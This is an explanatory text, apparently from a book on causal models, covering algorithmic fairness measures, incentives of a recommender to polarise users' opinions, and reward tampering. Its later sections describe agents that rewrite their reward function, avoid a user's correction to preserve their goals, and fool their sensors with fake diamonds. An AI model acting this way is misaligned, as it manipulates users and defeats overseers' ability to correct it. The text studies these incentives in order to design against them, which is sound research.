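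Everyone who passes the test is skilled. Half of A and 70% of B fail, which is 60% of everyone. The skilled people who fail are all in B and make up 20% of that group, or 10% of everyone. A predictor that uses only the test result therefore gives each person who fails a score of 0.1/0.6 = 0.167. If it also uses group membership, it can give 0 to people from A who fail and 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 to people from B who fail.

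| | Test only | Test and group | Same score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failed, group A | 0.167 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Failed, group B | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.5 |
| Average for A | 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for B | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.25 |

The predictor that uses only the test result introduces a gap of 0.167 between groups that are equally skilled. How much a failure indicates about skill depends on the test-taker's group, which this predictor doesn't use. Adding the group as an input closes the gap and makes the predictions more accurate.

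Ashurst and colleagues prove more generally that a diagram allows a model in which every optimal predictor has positive introduced total variation if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to G. That condition is easy to meet. For squared error, and for any other loss under which the expected label is an optimal prediction, they show that G must also be absent from the inputs and d-connected to the loss given the inputs, which means the diagram must admit value of information for G. If G is an input, the predictions for each group average out to that group's average label, so there is no incentive to introduce a gap.

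The guarantee depends on the loss. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, 80% of male applicants have degrees in maths and 20% in statistics, with the proportions reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Under squared error, the most accurate predictions are 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap between the average predictions for men and women is 0.012, the same as in the labels. If each prediction must be "pass" or "fail" and every mistake counts equally, the most accurate predictor assigns "pass" to every mathematician and "fail" to every statistician, which widens the gap to 0.6.

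The same thing happens to groups A and B if an employer hires everyone who scores above 0.5. The employer then hires half of A and 30% of B. Giving the predictor each person's group as an input doesn't change this, since 0.286 is still below the threshold. Hiring people at random, with probability equal to their score, would keep the averages equal, but few employers would accept that.

Ashurst and colleagues tested how often the problem arises by generating random six-variable models that met their graphical conditions, 1,000 for each of the two theorems. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models with pass-or-fail predictions and in 16% of those with a loss like squared error. The probabilities were also random, so these percentages are not estimates for real hiring or lending. They do show that a diagram can meet the conditions with little introduced total variation.

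### Equal averages and fair treatment of individuals

Knowing the group doesn't make the predictor counterfactually fair. A skilled member of B who failed the test would have passed it as a member of A, and the predictor would have given them a score of 1 instead of 0.286. The test is requisite whether or not the predictor knows the group, so there is a response incentive on the group either way.

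Only rules that ignore both the test and the group are counterfactually fair here. Unskilled people fail in both groups, so a fair rule has to treat failures from A and B alike. Some people who fail in B would have passed in A, so a fair rule also has to treat passes and failures alike. The best such rule under squared error predicts 0.5 for everyone, and its error is three times that of the predictor that uses only the test.

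The algorithm that Kusner and colleagues propose would avoid this result by applying the definition to its prediction, a function of hidden skill, rather than to the score a person receives. That function is counterfactually fair because group membership does not affect skill. The algorithm then reports the function's average given the person's test result and group. These averages are the scores in the "test and group" column, and they are not counterfactually fair.

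Ashurst and colleagues point out a disadvantage to individuals in a similar example, a music test that misses some talented women. Adding gender as an input raises the prediction for women who fail from about 0.10 to 0.14. It slightly lowers the prediction for women who pass, from 0.905 to 0.903, because a woman's pass is weaker evidence than a man's, and a talented woman who passed could reasonably object to this.

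Measuring only the total gap can also miss effects along particular paths. Suppose reviewers score degrees in maths and statistics equally, at 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Four in five mathematicians are men and four in five statisticians are women. A model given only the degree learns to predict 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the predictions, so introduced total variation is negative. But all of the 0.72 comes through the choice of degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' scores. Ashurst and colleagues call this a *path-specific introduced effect*. An auditor who had approved the path gender → degree → prediction, on the grounds that employers may consider degrees, would have missed this effect.

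### Objections to counterfactuals about race and gender

Heckerman and Shachter's doubt about interventions on a person's sex applies here, because do(G = g′) could mean giving a person different ancestors, a different childhood neighbourhood or a different name on their CV, and each change would give a different answer. If race consists partly of how society treats people, it may be impossible to change someone's race alone and treat the change in their social circumstances as an effect. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that group membership is very difficult to formalise and that a narrow definition may miss real injustice. On both points they cite a 2018 law review article by Kohler-Hausmann on the dangers of "counterfactual causal thinking" about racial discrimination.

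Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be feasible alone even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, experiments that randomise the names on job applications intervene on perceived race. This argument is convincing for questions about how an employer reads a CV, but it helps less with the grade diagram, where race acts through a child's schooling and the modeller has to decide which parts of the child's life would have been different.

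Even when their meaning is clear, these counterfactuals are hard to check. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of structural functions fit the same data, including data from experiments on every variable, which is close to Dawid's complaint about deterministic functions. They suggest treating any causal model as provisional and, where several are plausible, requiring approximate fairness in all of them. They say that comparing only average predictions under do(G = g) and do(G = g′) is not a solution, because a system that discriminates against half the people in a group and in favour of the other half could still have equal averages.

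Another objection is that counterfactual fairness is too strict. If race affects whether people repay loans, say through discrimination by employers, then a lender that predicted every default perfectly would still violate counterfactual fairness, even though its introduced total variation would be zero. Kusner and colleagues accept that such a lender would be unfair, since in their view it would be passing on a disadvantage outside the borrower's control. Someone who thinks lenders are responsible only for the disparities they add will prefer introduced total variation, the measure that Ashurst and colleagues use. The two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of past injustice, and they can't settle that with a causal diagram. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness are a compromise that allows influence along approved paths, but the example of the two degrees shows that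 deciding which paths to approve can be hard.

Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions in each group. One paper claims in its title that counterfactual fairness "is basically demographic parity", and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that claim. If nothing causes both race and the other variables, a predictor that uses only variables unaffected by race will give every group the same distribution of predictions. But parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. If the scores in the "test and group" column were used as probabilities of being hired, members of both groups would have a 50% chance on average, but an unskilled person would have no chance in A and a 28.6% chance in B.

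*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues more generally that any formal definition of fairness can be studied within a causal model, and that doing so exposes assumptions that intuitive notions leave unstated. Even people who reject counterfactual fairness as a standard therefore have a good reason to draw the diagram.

### From one prediction to a sequence of decisions

When a system makes repeated decisions about the same person, race or gender can affect each decision through the person's current state and through earlier states and decisions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extend counterfactual fairness to this setting. Their motivating case is PowerED, a trial in which a reinforcement learning system chose a weekly treatment for patients at risk of harm from opioids. It could assign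 a short automated call, a longer recorded one or 20 minutes with a counsellor. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite greater sensitivity to pain, so a system that relies on reported pain might give them less time with counsellors.

A policy is counterfactually fair in their sense if, at every step, each action would have the same probability had the patient belonged to another group, given the same random inputs and past actions. Wang and colleagues achieve this by replacing the state that the policy observes with a list of the states the patient would have been in as a member of each group, and the reward with a weighted average of the corresponding rewards. The list is the same whichever group the patient really belongs to, so any policy that depends only on the list is fair. The new states and rewards form a Markov decision process, so standard algorithms can find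 the best fair policy. Like deleting the high school, this cuts the path from race to the decision, but it keeps much more information.

The method requires that a patient's random inputs can be worked out exactly from their history. The pass-or-fail test for groups A and B doesn't meet this requirement, because a person in B who fails may or may not be skilled. This is why no informative rule was fair for that test.

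Wang and colleagues also assume that the random inputs are added to states and rewards. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) need only assume that each state variable and reward rises with a single random input of its own. They match percentiles across groups, so if a patient's pain score is at the 70th percentile for their own group, the counterfactual score is the 70th percentile for the other group. For later weeks, they also take into account the previous week's treatment and counterfactual score.

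Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on data from 207 PowerED patients. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient's group changed.

| Policy | Unfairness by ethnicity | Unfairness by sex | Estimated reward (ethnicity analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all inputs | 0.46 | 0.66 | 57.26 |
| Leaves out the sensitive attribute | 0.17 | 0.06 | 57.36 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.07 | 57.19 |
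| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.09 | 57.26 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 56.92 |

Leaving out ethnicity removed most, but not all, of the unfairness. Leaving out sex worked better than either method, perhaps because sex has little to do with pain scores and estimating counterfactuals adds errors. The rewards differ by less than their standard deviation of about 0.7 across repeated runs, so we can't tell from these data how much reward fairer policies lose. In simulations, where Zhang and colleagues knew the true model, fairer policies generally earned less reward. The unfairness scores for real patients depend on counterfactuals that Zhang and colleagues estimated with their own method, which may favour that method.

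Both papers hold past actions fixed, so if an earlier system gave Hispanic patients fewer calls with counsellors, the definition does not require the new policy to make up for it. Fairness in each decision also does not guarantee that groups end up equally well off, since the same treatment may help one group more than another. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) instead measures long-term fairness by the difference between groups in their members' expected improvement in qualifications, and splits that difference into direct, indirect and spurious effects of the policy. The direct effect is particularly sensitive to policy optimisation, so the paper trains policies to balance equal gains in qualifications against a short-term requirement about who benefits from each decision.

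## What an optimal agent seeks to influence: value of control and instrumental control incentives

The small recommender earns 6.4 clicks per user by showing everyone the polarising post. It would earn 9 if it could polarise every user directly and then show them the neutral post, which is more pleasant to read. It would also gain if users arrived already polarised, but no post can change the opinions users held before seeing it. A variable has *value of control* if the agent would gain from being able to set it. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable only if the agent's decision affects its utility through that variable.

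### Value of control

Everitt and colleagues define value of control by giving the agent an extra power. A variable X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_π,g E_π[U_g],

where U is total utility, g is a soft intervention on X (a new function of X's parents and random input), and U_g is total utility after that intervention. On the right-hand side, the agent picks its policy and g together. X can be any variable except the decision.

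For the user's opinion, the left-hand side is 6.4. The right-hand side is 5 − 0 + 4 = 9, because the best choice is to set O = 1 for everyone and show the neutral post. Controlling opinion therefore adds 2.6 clicks per user and removes the recommender's reason to show the polarising post.

The definition allows soft interventions because fixing a variable at a constant can destroy what makes it useful. The robot at the bridge has an expected utility of 0.54 with its sensor. Fixing the reading at "safe" would make it uninformative, and the robot could then achieve at most 0. A soft intervention can make the reading always match the bridge's condition, which raises expected utility to 0.8. The reading therefore has a value of control of 0.26, even though changing it does not affect the bridge. Making the bridge always safe would be worth 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. *Understanding Agent Incentives using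 Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which calls value of control an "intervention incentive", distinguishes incentives for information, as with the reading, from incentives for direct control, as with the bridge. A variable with value of control always has at least one of the two.

A diagram with one decision admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node, possibly through the decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a man who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. He might want a more accurate forecast, but he has nothing to gain from controlling the newspaper. The original diagram has a path from the newspaper through his decision to the greenness of the grass. However, the newspaper's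 arrival gives him no information about the weather, so the minimal reduction drops the information link from the newspaper to his decision.

X has no value of control if the minimal reduction contains no path from X to utility. A soft intervention on X changes its function but not the graph, so the changed model also has an optimal policy that uses only the links in the minimal reduction. Without a path from X to utility along those links, this policy achieves the same expected utility in the original model. Controlling X therefore cannot increase the maximum expected utility.

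Conversely, if a path avoids the decision, we can set X to 0 by default and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. Setting X to 1 then raises utility from 0 to 1. If the path goes through the decision, we can use the construction for response incentives, changing only the default value of X to 0 so that the agent's observation carries no information until the agent sets X to 1.

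### Instrumental control incentives

An outcome can have value of control even if the agent has no means of bringing it about. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if no move could make that happen. They proposed a narrower concept, which they first called a control incentive.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some combination of observations pa with positive probability, and some decision d, such that

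E_π*[U(D, X(d)) | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Here U(D, X(d)) is the total utility when the agent makes its actual decision D but X takes the value it would have had under d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if changing the first copy alone would change its expected utility.

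The recommender observes nothing, and its only optimal policy is to show the polarising post. If we switch only the first copy of the decision to "neutral", users still see the polarising post but hold the opinions they would have held after a neutral one. Average clicks fall from 6.4 to 4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

To include users' original opinions, let P = 1 if a user was polarised before seeing the post, and let O = max(P, D × N), so that polarised users stay polarised. If everyone starts with P = 0, the earlier figures do not change. Setting P = 1 for everyone would raise the best attainable average to 9, so the original opinion has a value of control of 2.6. But the post does not affect P, so whichever value we give the first copy of the decision, P stays at 0 and users still click 6.4 times on average. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive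 on P.

An instrumental control incentive does not always lead the agent to change the variable. Suppose again that polarisation adds only one click instead of four. The optimal recommender then shows neutral posts and gets 5 clicks. If users saw those posts with the opinions that polarising posts would have given them, they would click 5.6 times on average. Because this differs from 5, the recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, although it polarises nobody. Switching to polarising posts would gain 0.6 clicks through opinion but lose 1 directly. If polarising posts became pleasant enough that the direct loss fell below 0.6 clicks, the optimal recommender would start showing them.

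### What a path does and does not establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node.

To prove that there is no incentive without such a path, take any model with the diagram and any policy. If D had a path to X and X had a path to a utility node, joining them would give the path we have assumed to be missing. So at least one of these two cases must hold:

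- **D has no directed path to X.** Setting D to d leaves the functions for X and all its causes unchanged, and none of them takes D as an input, even indirectly. For every setting ε of the random inputs, X therefore has the same value as before. Holding X at a value that it would have had anyway changes nothing, so utility is the same.
- **X has no directed path to any utility node.** Whatever value we give X, every utility node and all its other causes are computed as before, so utility is again the same.

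In both cases U(D, X(d)) = U for every ε, so the two expectations are equal for every d and every combination of observations, and there is no incentive on X. This holds whether or not the policy is optimal, so if the diagram is right, even a poorly trained agent's decision cannot affect its utility through X.

For the other direction, suppose there is a path from D through X to a utility node. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy is to always choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, the rest of the path would copy that value and utility would be 0, so this model has an instrumental control incentive on X.

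Other models with the same diagram may have no such incentive. For example, polarisation might make half of the users it affects click four more times and the other half four fewer. Opinion would then affect clicks for every polarised user, and the diagram would still have the path post → opinion → clicks. But the gains and losses would cancel on average, so changing opinion would not change the recommender's expected utility.

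Because the test is complete, a designer who finds a path needs to know something about the functions to tell whether the path matters. The test also gives only a yes or no, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

Because of this asymmetry, designers who aren't sure whether a post affects opinion should include the arrow. An unnecessary arrow can lead to a finding of an incentive that isn't there, which may waste some of the designer's effort, but a missing arrow can hide a real incentive.

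### Side effects and correlation

Suppose that polarised users quarrel more with their relatives, and that the quarrels have no effect on clicks. The optimal recommender causes these quarrels, and they correlate perfectly with clicks among the people who see its posts, since the users who quarrel click 8 times and the rest click 4 times. But there is no path from quarrels to clicks, so the quarrels are a side effect, with neither value of control nor an instrumental control incentive. If a counsellor stopped all the quarrels, the recommender would get the same number of clicks and keep showing the same posts.

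The user's opinion can also correlate with utility when the agent has no incentive to influence it. In the rival account, where long clicking sessions polarise people, opinions and clicks are just as strongly correlated. But holding opinion at the value it would take under neutral posts would leave average clicks at 6.4, so the agent has no incentive to influence opinion.

The harm to a family is the same whether or not the recommender gains from it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the extended version of the AAAI paper, therefore adds the *impact incentive*. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes it as covering an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether this helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect. By that description, it covers the users' new opinions and their quarrels, but not their original opinions,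 which the recommender cannot affect. Formal accounts of intention are closer to the instrumental control incentive, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account leads to the same graphical condition.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

The recommender has an incentive to influence users' opinions only if posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect its reward. Carey and colleagues think a designer can do little about how posts affect opinions, so they propose changing the reward. They reward the recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from users' *original* opinions, instead of for real clicks.

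The table shows what the two diagrams admit. In both diagrams, the recommender consults a model of the user's original opinions before choosing a post.

| Variable | Value of control, real clicks | Instrumental control incentive, real clicks | Value of control, predicted clicks | Instrumental control incentive, predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model of original opinion | Yes | No | Yes | No |
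| Opinion after the post | Yes | Yes | No | No |

With the original numbers, the correct prediction for unpolarised users is 5 clicks on a neutral post and 4 on a polarising one, so the redesigned recommender shows neutral posts and polarises nobody. Actual clicks fall from 6.4 to 5 per user.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, an online critique of the redesign by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives an example with longer-term effects. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who doesn't click the next link leaves. Users click a link to a cat post with probability 50%. They click a first panda post with probability only 40%, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 2 clicks (0.4 × 5), compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. A recommender that ignores the change in opinion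 predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it chooses cats.

The redesign can still leave users polarised. If the polarising post were one click more attractive in itself, the predictions would be 6 for that post and 5 for the neutral one, so the recommender would show the polarising post and polarise 60% of users as a side effect. The same comment notes that if every available post changes opinions, so will any recommender that picks among them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) therefore treats removing a control incentive as safe only where the variable is stable, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm.

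### When the predictor brings the incentive back

The redesign works only if the predicted clicks exclude the effect of changed opinions. A predictor trained on ordinary logs from the small recommender will learn that polarising posts get 6.4 clicks and neutral posts get 5. Rewarding the recommender for those predictions gives it the same incentive to show polarising posts as rewarding it for real clicks. The diagram still has no path from the changed opinion to the reward, so the test correctly shows no instrumental control incentive, but the recommender polarises as many users as before. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Here the type of post is a proxy for the opinion it produces.

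The critique suggests a predictor that treats posts as independent of each other, or one that learns from users who each saw only one post. Both assume that a single post has little effect on opinion before the clicks are counted, which is false in the small recommender. The comment on the critique objects that independence between posts is unrealistic and that using one post per user would discard most of the training data. It also doubts that a real system could infer one person's original opinions from past clicks. Pooling data from many users would help, but would make it hard to separate opinions before and after the recommender's influence.

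Armstrong and Gorman show that even a predictor with the right inputs can learn the wrong relationship. In their example, a game matches new players against stronger opponents who carry an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference and buys one. To remove the incentive to manipulate players, the designers base the reward on the purchases predicted from a player's original ranking of the weapons.

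This works if the choice is between a cheap sword and an equally good but flashier one. A player learns to use a sword from either opponent, so only the ranking differs. If the original ranking is restored, the predictor predicts that the player will buy the cheap sword in both cases.

If the expensive weapon is a mace, losing to it also teaches the player how to use a mace. Ranking and skill change together in all the data, so the data can't show which of them leads to the purchase. A predictor that attributes the purchase to skill will still expect the player to buy the mace after the original ranking is restored, so the algorithm still has an incentive to manipulate. Data from a few unusual players might distinguish the two explanations, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power but likes the look of the mace. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents based on how those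 few players behave.

One of the researchers behind the redesign replied that the absence of a control incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from influence. They had since added the word "instrumental" to the name to distinguish these incentives from side effects. Another reply in the thread argued that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable. That seems right in the mace example, where the original ranking appears in the reward's definition but the predictor doesn't use it.

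Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a similar problem in actor-critic systems, a common reinforcement learning design. An *actor* chooses actions to score highly with a *critic*, which learns to predict the real reward. These actions affect the environment's state, but the state is not on the path from the action to the critic's score, so there is no single-decision instrumental control incentive on the state. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. A diagram that treats the critic or the click predictor as fixed leaves out the training through which it learned this.

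## Tampering with the reward

The click predictor in the redesigned recommender helps produce the system's reward. An agent that can alter the process that produces its reward may be able to raise that reward without doing its task. *Reward tampering* is an agent's inappropriate influence on this process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) looks for agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper, however capable the agent becomes.

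### Tampering and gaming

A reward process usually includes a program that turns information about the world into a number (the *implemented reward function*) and sensors that supply the information. Often, users can also correct the program. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering:

- *Reward-function tampering* changes the program or the feedback that trains it. Designers rely on certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the source code alone, to make the implemented reward function match the intended one sooner or later. An agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update, which always gives the highest reward.
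- *Input tampering* changes how the program's information relates to the world, beyond the range that the designers intended. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

An agent can *game* a badly specified reward without tampering with the reward program or its inputs. If the reward function gives a high reward for a state that nobody wants, the agent only has to reach that state. Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the agent corrupts the program's inputs but leaves the program intact.

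An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't specify which part of the environment is the reward function or what conditions the designers relied on, so it can't distinguish tampering from any other behaviour. The paper therefore adds the reward function to the diagram as a variable. F_t is the reward function in force at step t, and F* is the intended one. In state S_t, the agent receives F_t(S_t), while the designers would like it to receive F*(S_t). Each new function depends on the previous one, on F*, and on the latest state and action.

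The agent's first decision D₁ can now affect the reward R₂ in two ways. It can change the world, along the path D₁ → S₂ → R₂, or the reward function, along D₁ → F₂ → R₂. Because of the second path, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test each design on a small grid of tiles where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, determine the reward at every step:

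reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in goal area)

The parameters mistakenly start reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both. But the agent can also flip each parameter by stepping on that parameter's own tile. The designers rely on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

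With one diamond and two rocks, the possible rewards per step are:

| In the goal area | Initial parameters | After the user's correction | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Everything | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the rewards it will receive, regardless of which function produces them. The highest reward in the table is 3, which an optimal agent gets by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting everything. Under the intended function, this gives a reward of −1 per step, which is worse than leaving the goal area empty.

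### Optimising the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber came across this problem while designing "Gödel machines", which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution, published in 2007, was for the agent to evaluate possible futures with the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

F_k(S_{k+1}) + F_k(S_{k+2}) + … + F_k(S_m)

instead of F_{k+1}(S_{k+1}) + … + F_m(S_m), where m is the last step. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. In the gridworld, the agent has nothing to gain from flipping the diamond parameter, because it evaluates the result with the initial parameters. Those give 1 for collecting everything and 2 for collecting only the rocks.

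However, if someone changes the function before the next step, the agent will then maximise a different one. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then have to push them out again to make room for the diamond. This is called *time-inconsistency*. The agent's behaviour towards the user depends on whether it takes time-inconsistency into account when it plans.

If it does, it can predict that the user's correction would lead it to collect the diamond, which its current function scores at −1. Without the correction, it can score 2. It therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals for this reason. Everitt and colleagues represent the situation with a multi-agent diagram that treats the agent at each step as a separate agent with its own utility. The incentive runs along the path D₁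 → F₂ → D₂ → S₃ → R₃, where F₁ determines the reward R₃. By preserving its reward function, the agent at step one ensures that the agent at step two will pursue the same objective.

The agent can instead plan as if it will choose all its later actions using its current function. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea to design agents that people can safely interrupt. The diagram for this objective has no path from F₂ to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence F₂. In the gridworld, it meets the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended, without stepping on the parameter tiles to change them.

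This agent has no incentive to seek a correction either. If the user were in a far corner, away from the rocks, the agent would have no reason to go there and could keep gathering rocks indefinitely.

The choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. An agent that ignores future changes is also simpler to program, because one that plans for them has to predict its future reward functions and work backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each function it might have by then. Earlier analyses suggest that some variants of Sarsa plan for changes and that Q-learning ignores them.

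### Three assumptions about the reward function

These conclusions hold only if certain arrows are really missing from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can inspect it, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
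- The reward function is *uninformative* about how the state will change. If this fails, an agent that plans for changes may alter its reward function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.
- The reward function is *state-based*, meaning that the reward for each step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in force by then. Suppose the current function also paid a bonus whenever the diamond parameter was +1. The agent would then have an incentive to flip that parameter, even though it evaluates the future with its current function.

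If an agent plans for changes to its reward function, all three assumptions are needed to ensure that its only incentive is to preserve that function. If it ignores changes, the reward function doesn't have to be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it will not observe any later reward functions.

Everitt and colleagues expect that many real situations will not fully satisfy these assumptions, and suggest judging the consequences case by case. Privacy seems especially hard to guarantee for a commercial system, since customers and competitors have good reason to find out what its developer rewards.

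### Learning the intended reward

An agent could also plan for corrections without resisting them. To design such an agent, we can treat the reward function as the output of a learning process that takes data from the user as input. Armstrong and colleagues call this process *uninfluenceable* if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does.

One way to achieve this is *direct learning*, in which the agent maximises the intended reward F* even though it can't observe it. The agent starts with a prior probability for each function that F* could be, and a likelihood that gives the probability of each piece of user data under each of those functions. It uses the user data to update its beliefs about F* by Bayes' rule. The agent can't tamper with F* because F* is settled before the agent acts.

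Suppose the agent thinks the designers are equally likely to want diamonds but not rocks, or rocks but not diamonds. Pushing a diamond into the goal area then has an expected value of 0. If the user's corrections are right 90% of the time, a correction in favour of diamonds raises the expected value to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent therefore visits the user as soon as possible. Stepping on a parameter tile would be pointless, because the parameter would flip regardless of what the designers wanted, so the agent would learn nothing about F*.

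When versions of the three assumptions hold for the user's data, the agent's only incentive is to make the data more informative about F*. This is usually welcome, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

The likelihood is the weak point of this design. Since the agent never observes the intended rewards, it can't learn from experience how the user's data relates to them, so the designer has to specify the relationship. One proposal is to assume that users act more or less rationally to achieve the intended task, but this doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted. If the likelihood treated every change in the parameters as made by the user, an accidental step on a tile could leave the agent confident of something false. A wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction.

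A direct learner has to take into account what it would learn along each future it simulates. An easy mistake when programming one is to estimate F* from the data so far and then plan with that estimate. The resulting agent ignores future changes and has no incentive to visit the user.

In the second approach, the agent maximises a *counterfactual reward function*, the one that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a *twin network*, which has two copies of most variables, one for what really happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. Both copies share F*. The agent's reward is F̃_t(S_t), where F̃_t is the reward function in the counterfactual copy and S_t is the real state. The reward is therefore a nested counterfactual, like those in the recommender example.

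To evaluate a plan, the agent:

1. predicts the states and corrections that would follow;
2. infers from them what the user probably intends;
3. works out which reward functions the user would have installed under the safe policy;
4. evaluates the predicted states with those functions.

In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that, under this policy, the parameters would be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so it gathers diamonds whatever the real parameters are. No path leads from its real actions to the counterfactual function, so all it could gain by tampering is information about what that function would be.

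This agent can learn how corrections come about by observing them, so the designer doesn't have to specify a likelihood, provided that corrections work the same way in both worlds. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, the user might see the agent push a rock across a flowerbed and change the reward function to forbid it. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stood still and the user might never have thought of the rule, so the agent may ignore it.

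Both approaches can require a lot of computation, but they let an agent that is unsure about future corrections plan for several of them, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this advantage with the simpler design by making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

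### When the inputs are false

An agent may gain by giving its reward function false information, even if the function is correct and nobody can change it. In a second version of the gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by stepping on a special tile. The fakes move with the camera, like small pictures taped to the lens, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. A standard agent fills the view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

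The path that permits tampering runs from the agent's decision to the relationship between the world and the camera's view, then to the view and the reward. Everitt and colleagues define this relationship by the features that matter for the task, because a camera with a picture in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it. When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has less incentive to tamper, since covering the lens would hide information it may need. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one without losing this information.

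One solution is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations, which shows whether the agent has followed a given deterministic policy so far. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In this gridworld, it could reward the agent for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping.

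Everitt and colleagues admit that this is probably impractical, because a designer who can specify the right policy could simply program it. A useful reward function would have to recognise from the history that the task is complete, and leave the agent to find a good way of doing it. History-based rewards also can't prevent reward-function tampering in general, because once the agent has installed a new function, the old one can't penalise the agent for doing so.

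Another solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. An agent that plans with a predictive model often keeps a *belief state*, a summary of its past observations that helps it predict what it will see next. The reward function can use this summary as its input. Since the fake diamonds in the gridworld can be cleared, an agent that predicts its future views accurately has to keep track of the real diamonds too. Taping a picture to the lens changes the view but not where the agent believes the diamonds are, so a suitable reward function would give no reward for it. If the fakes were permanent, the agent could predict its views without knowing where the real diamonds were, and its belief state might leave them out.

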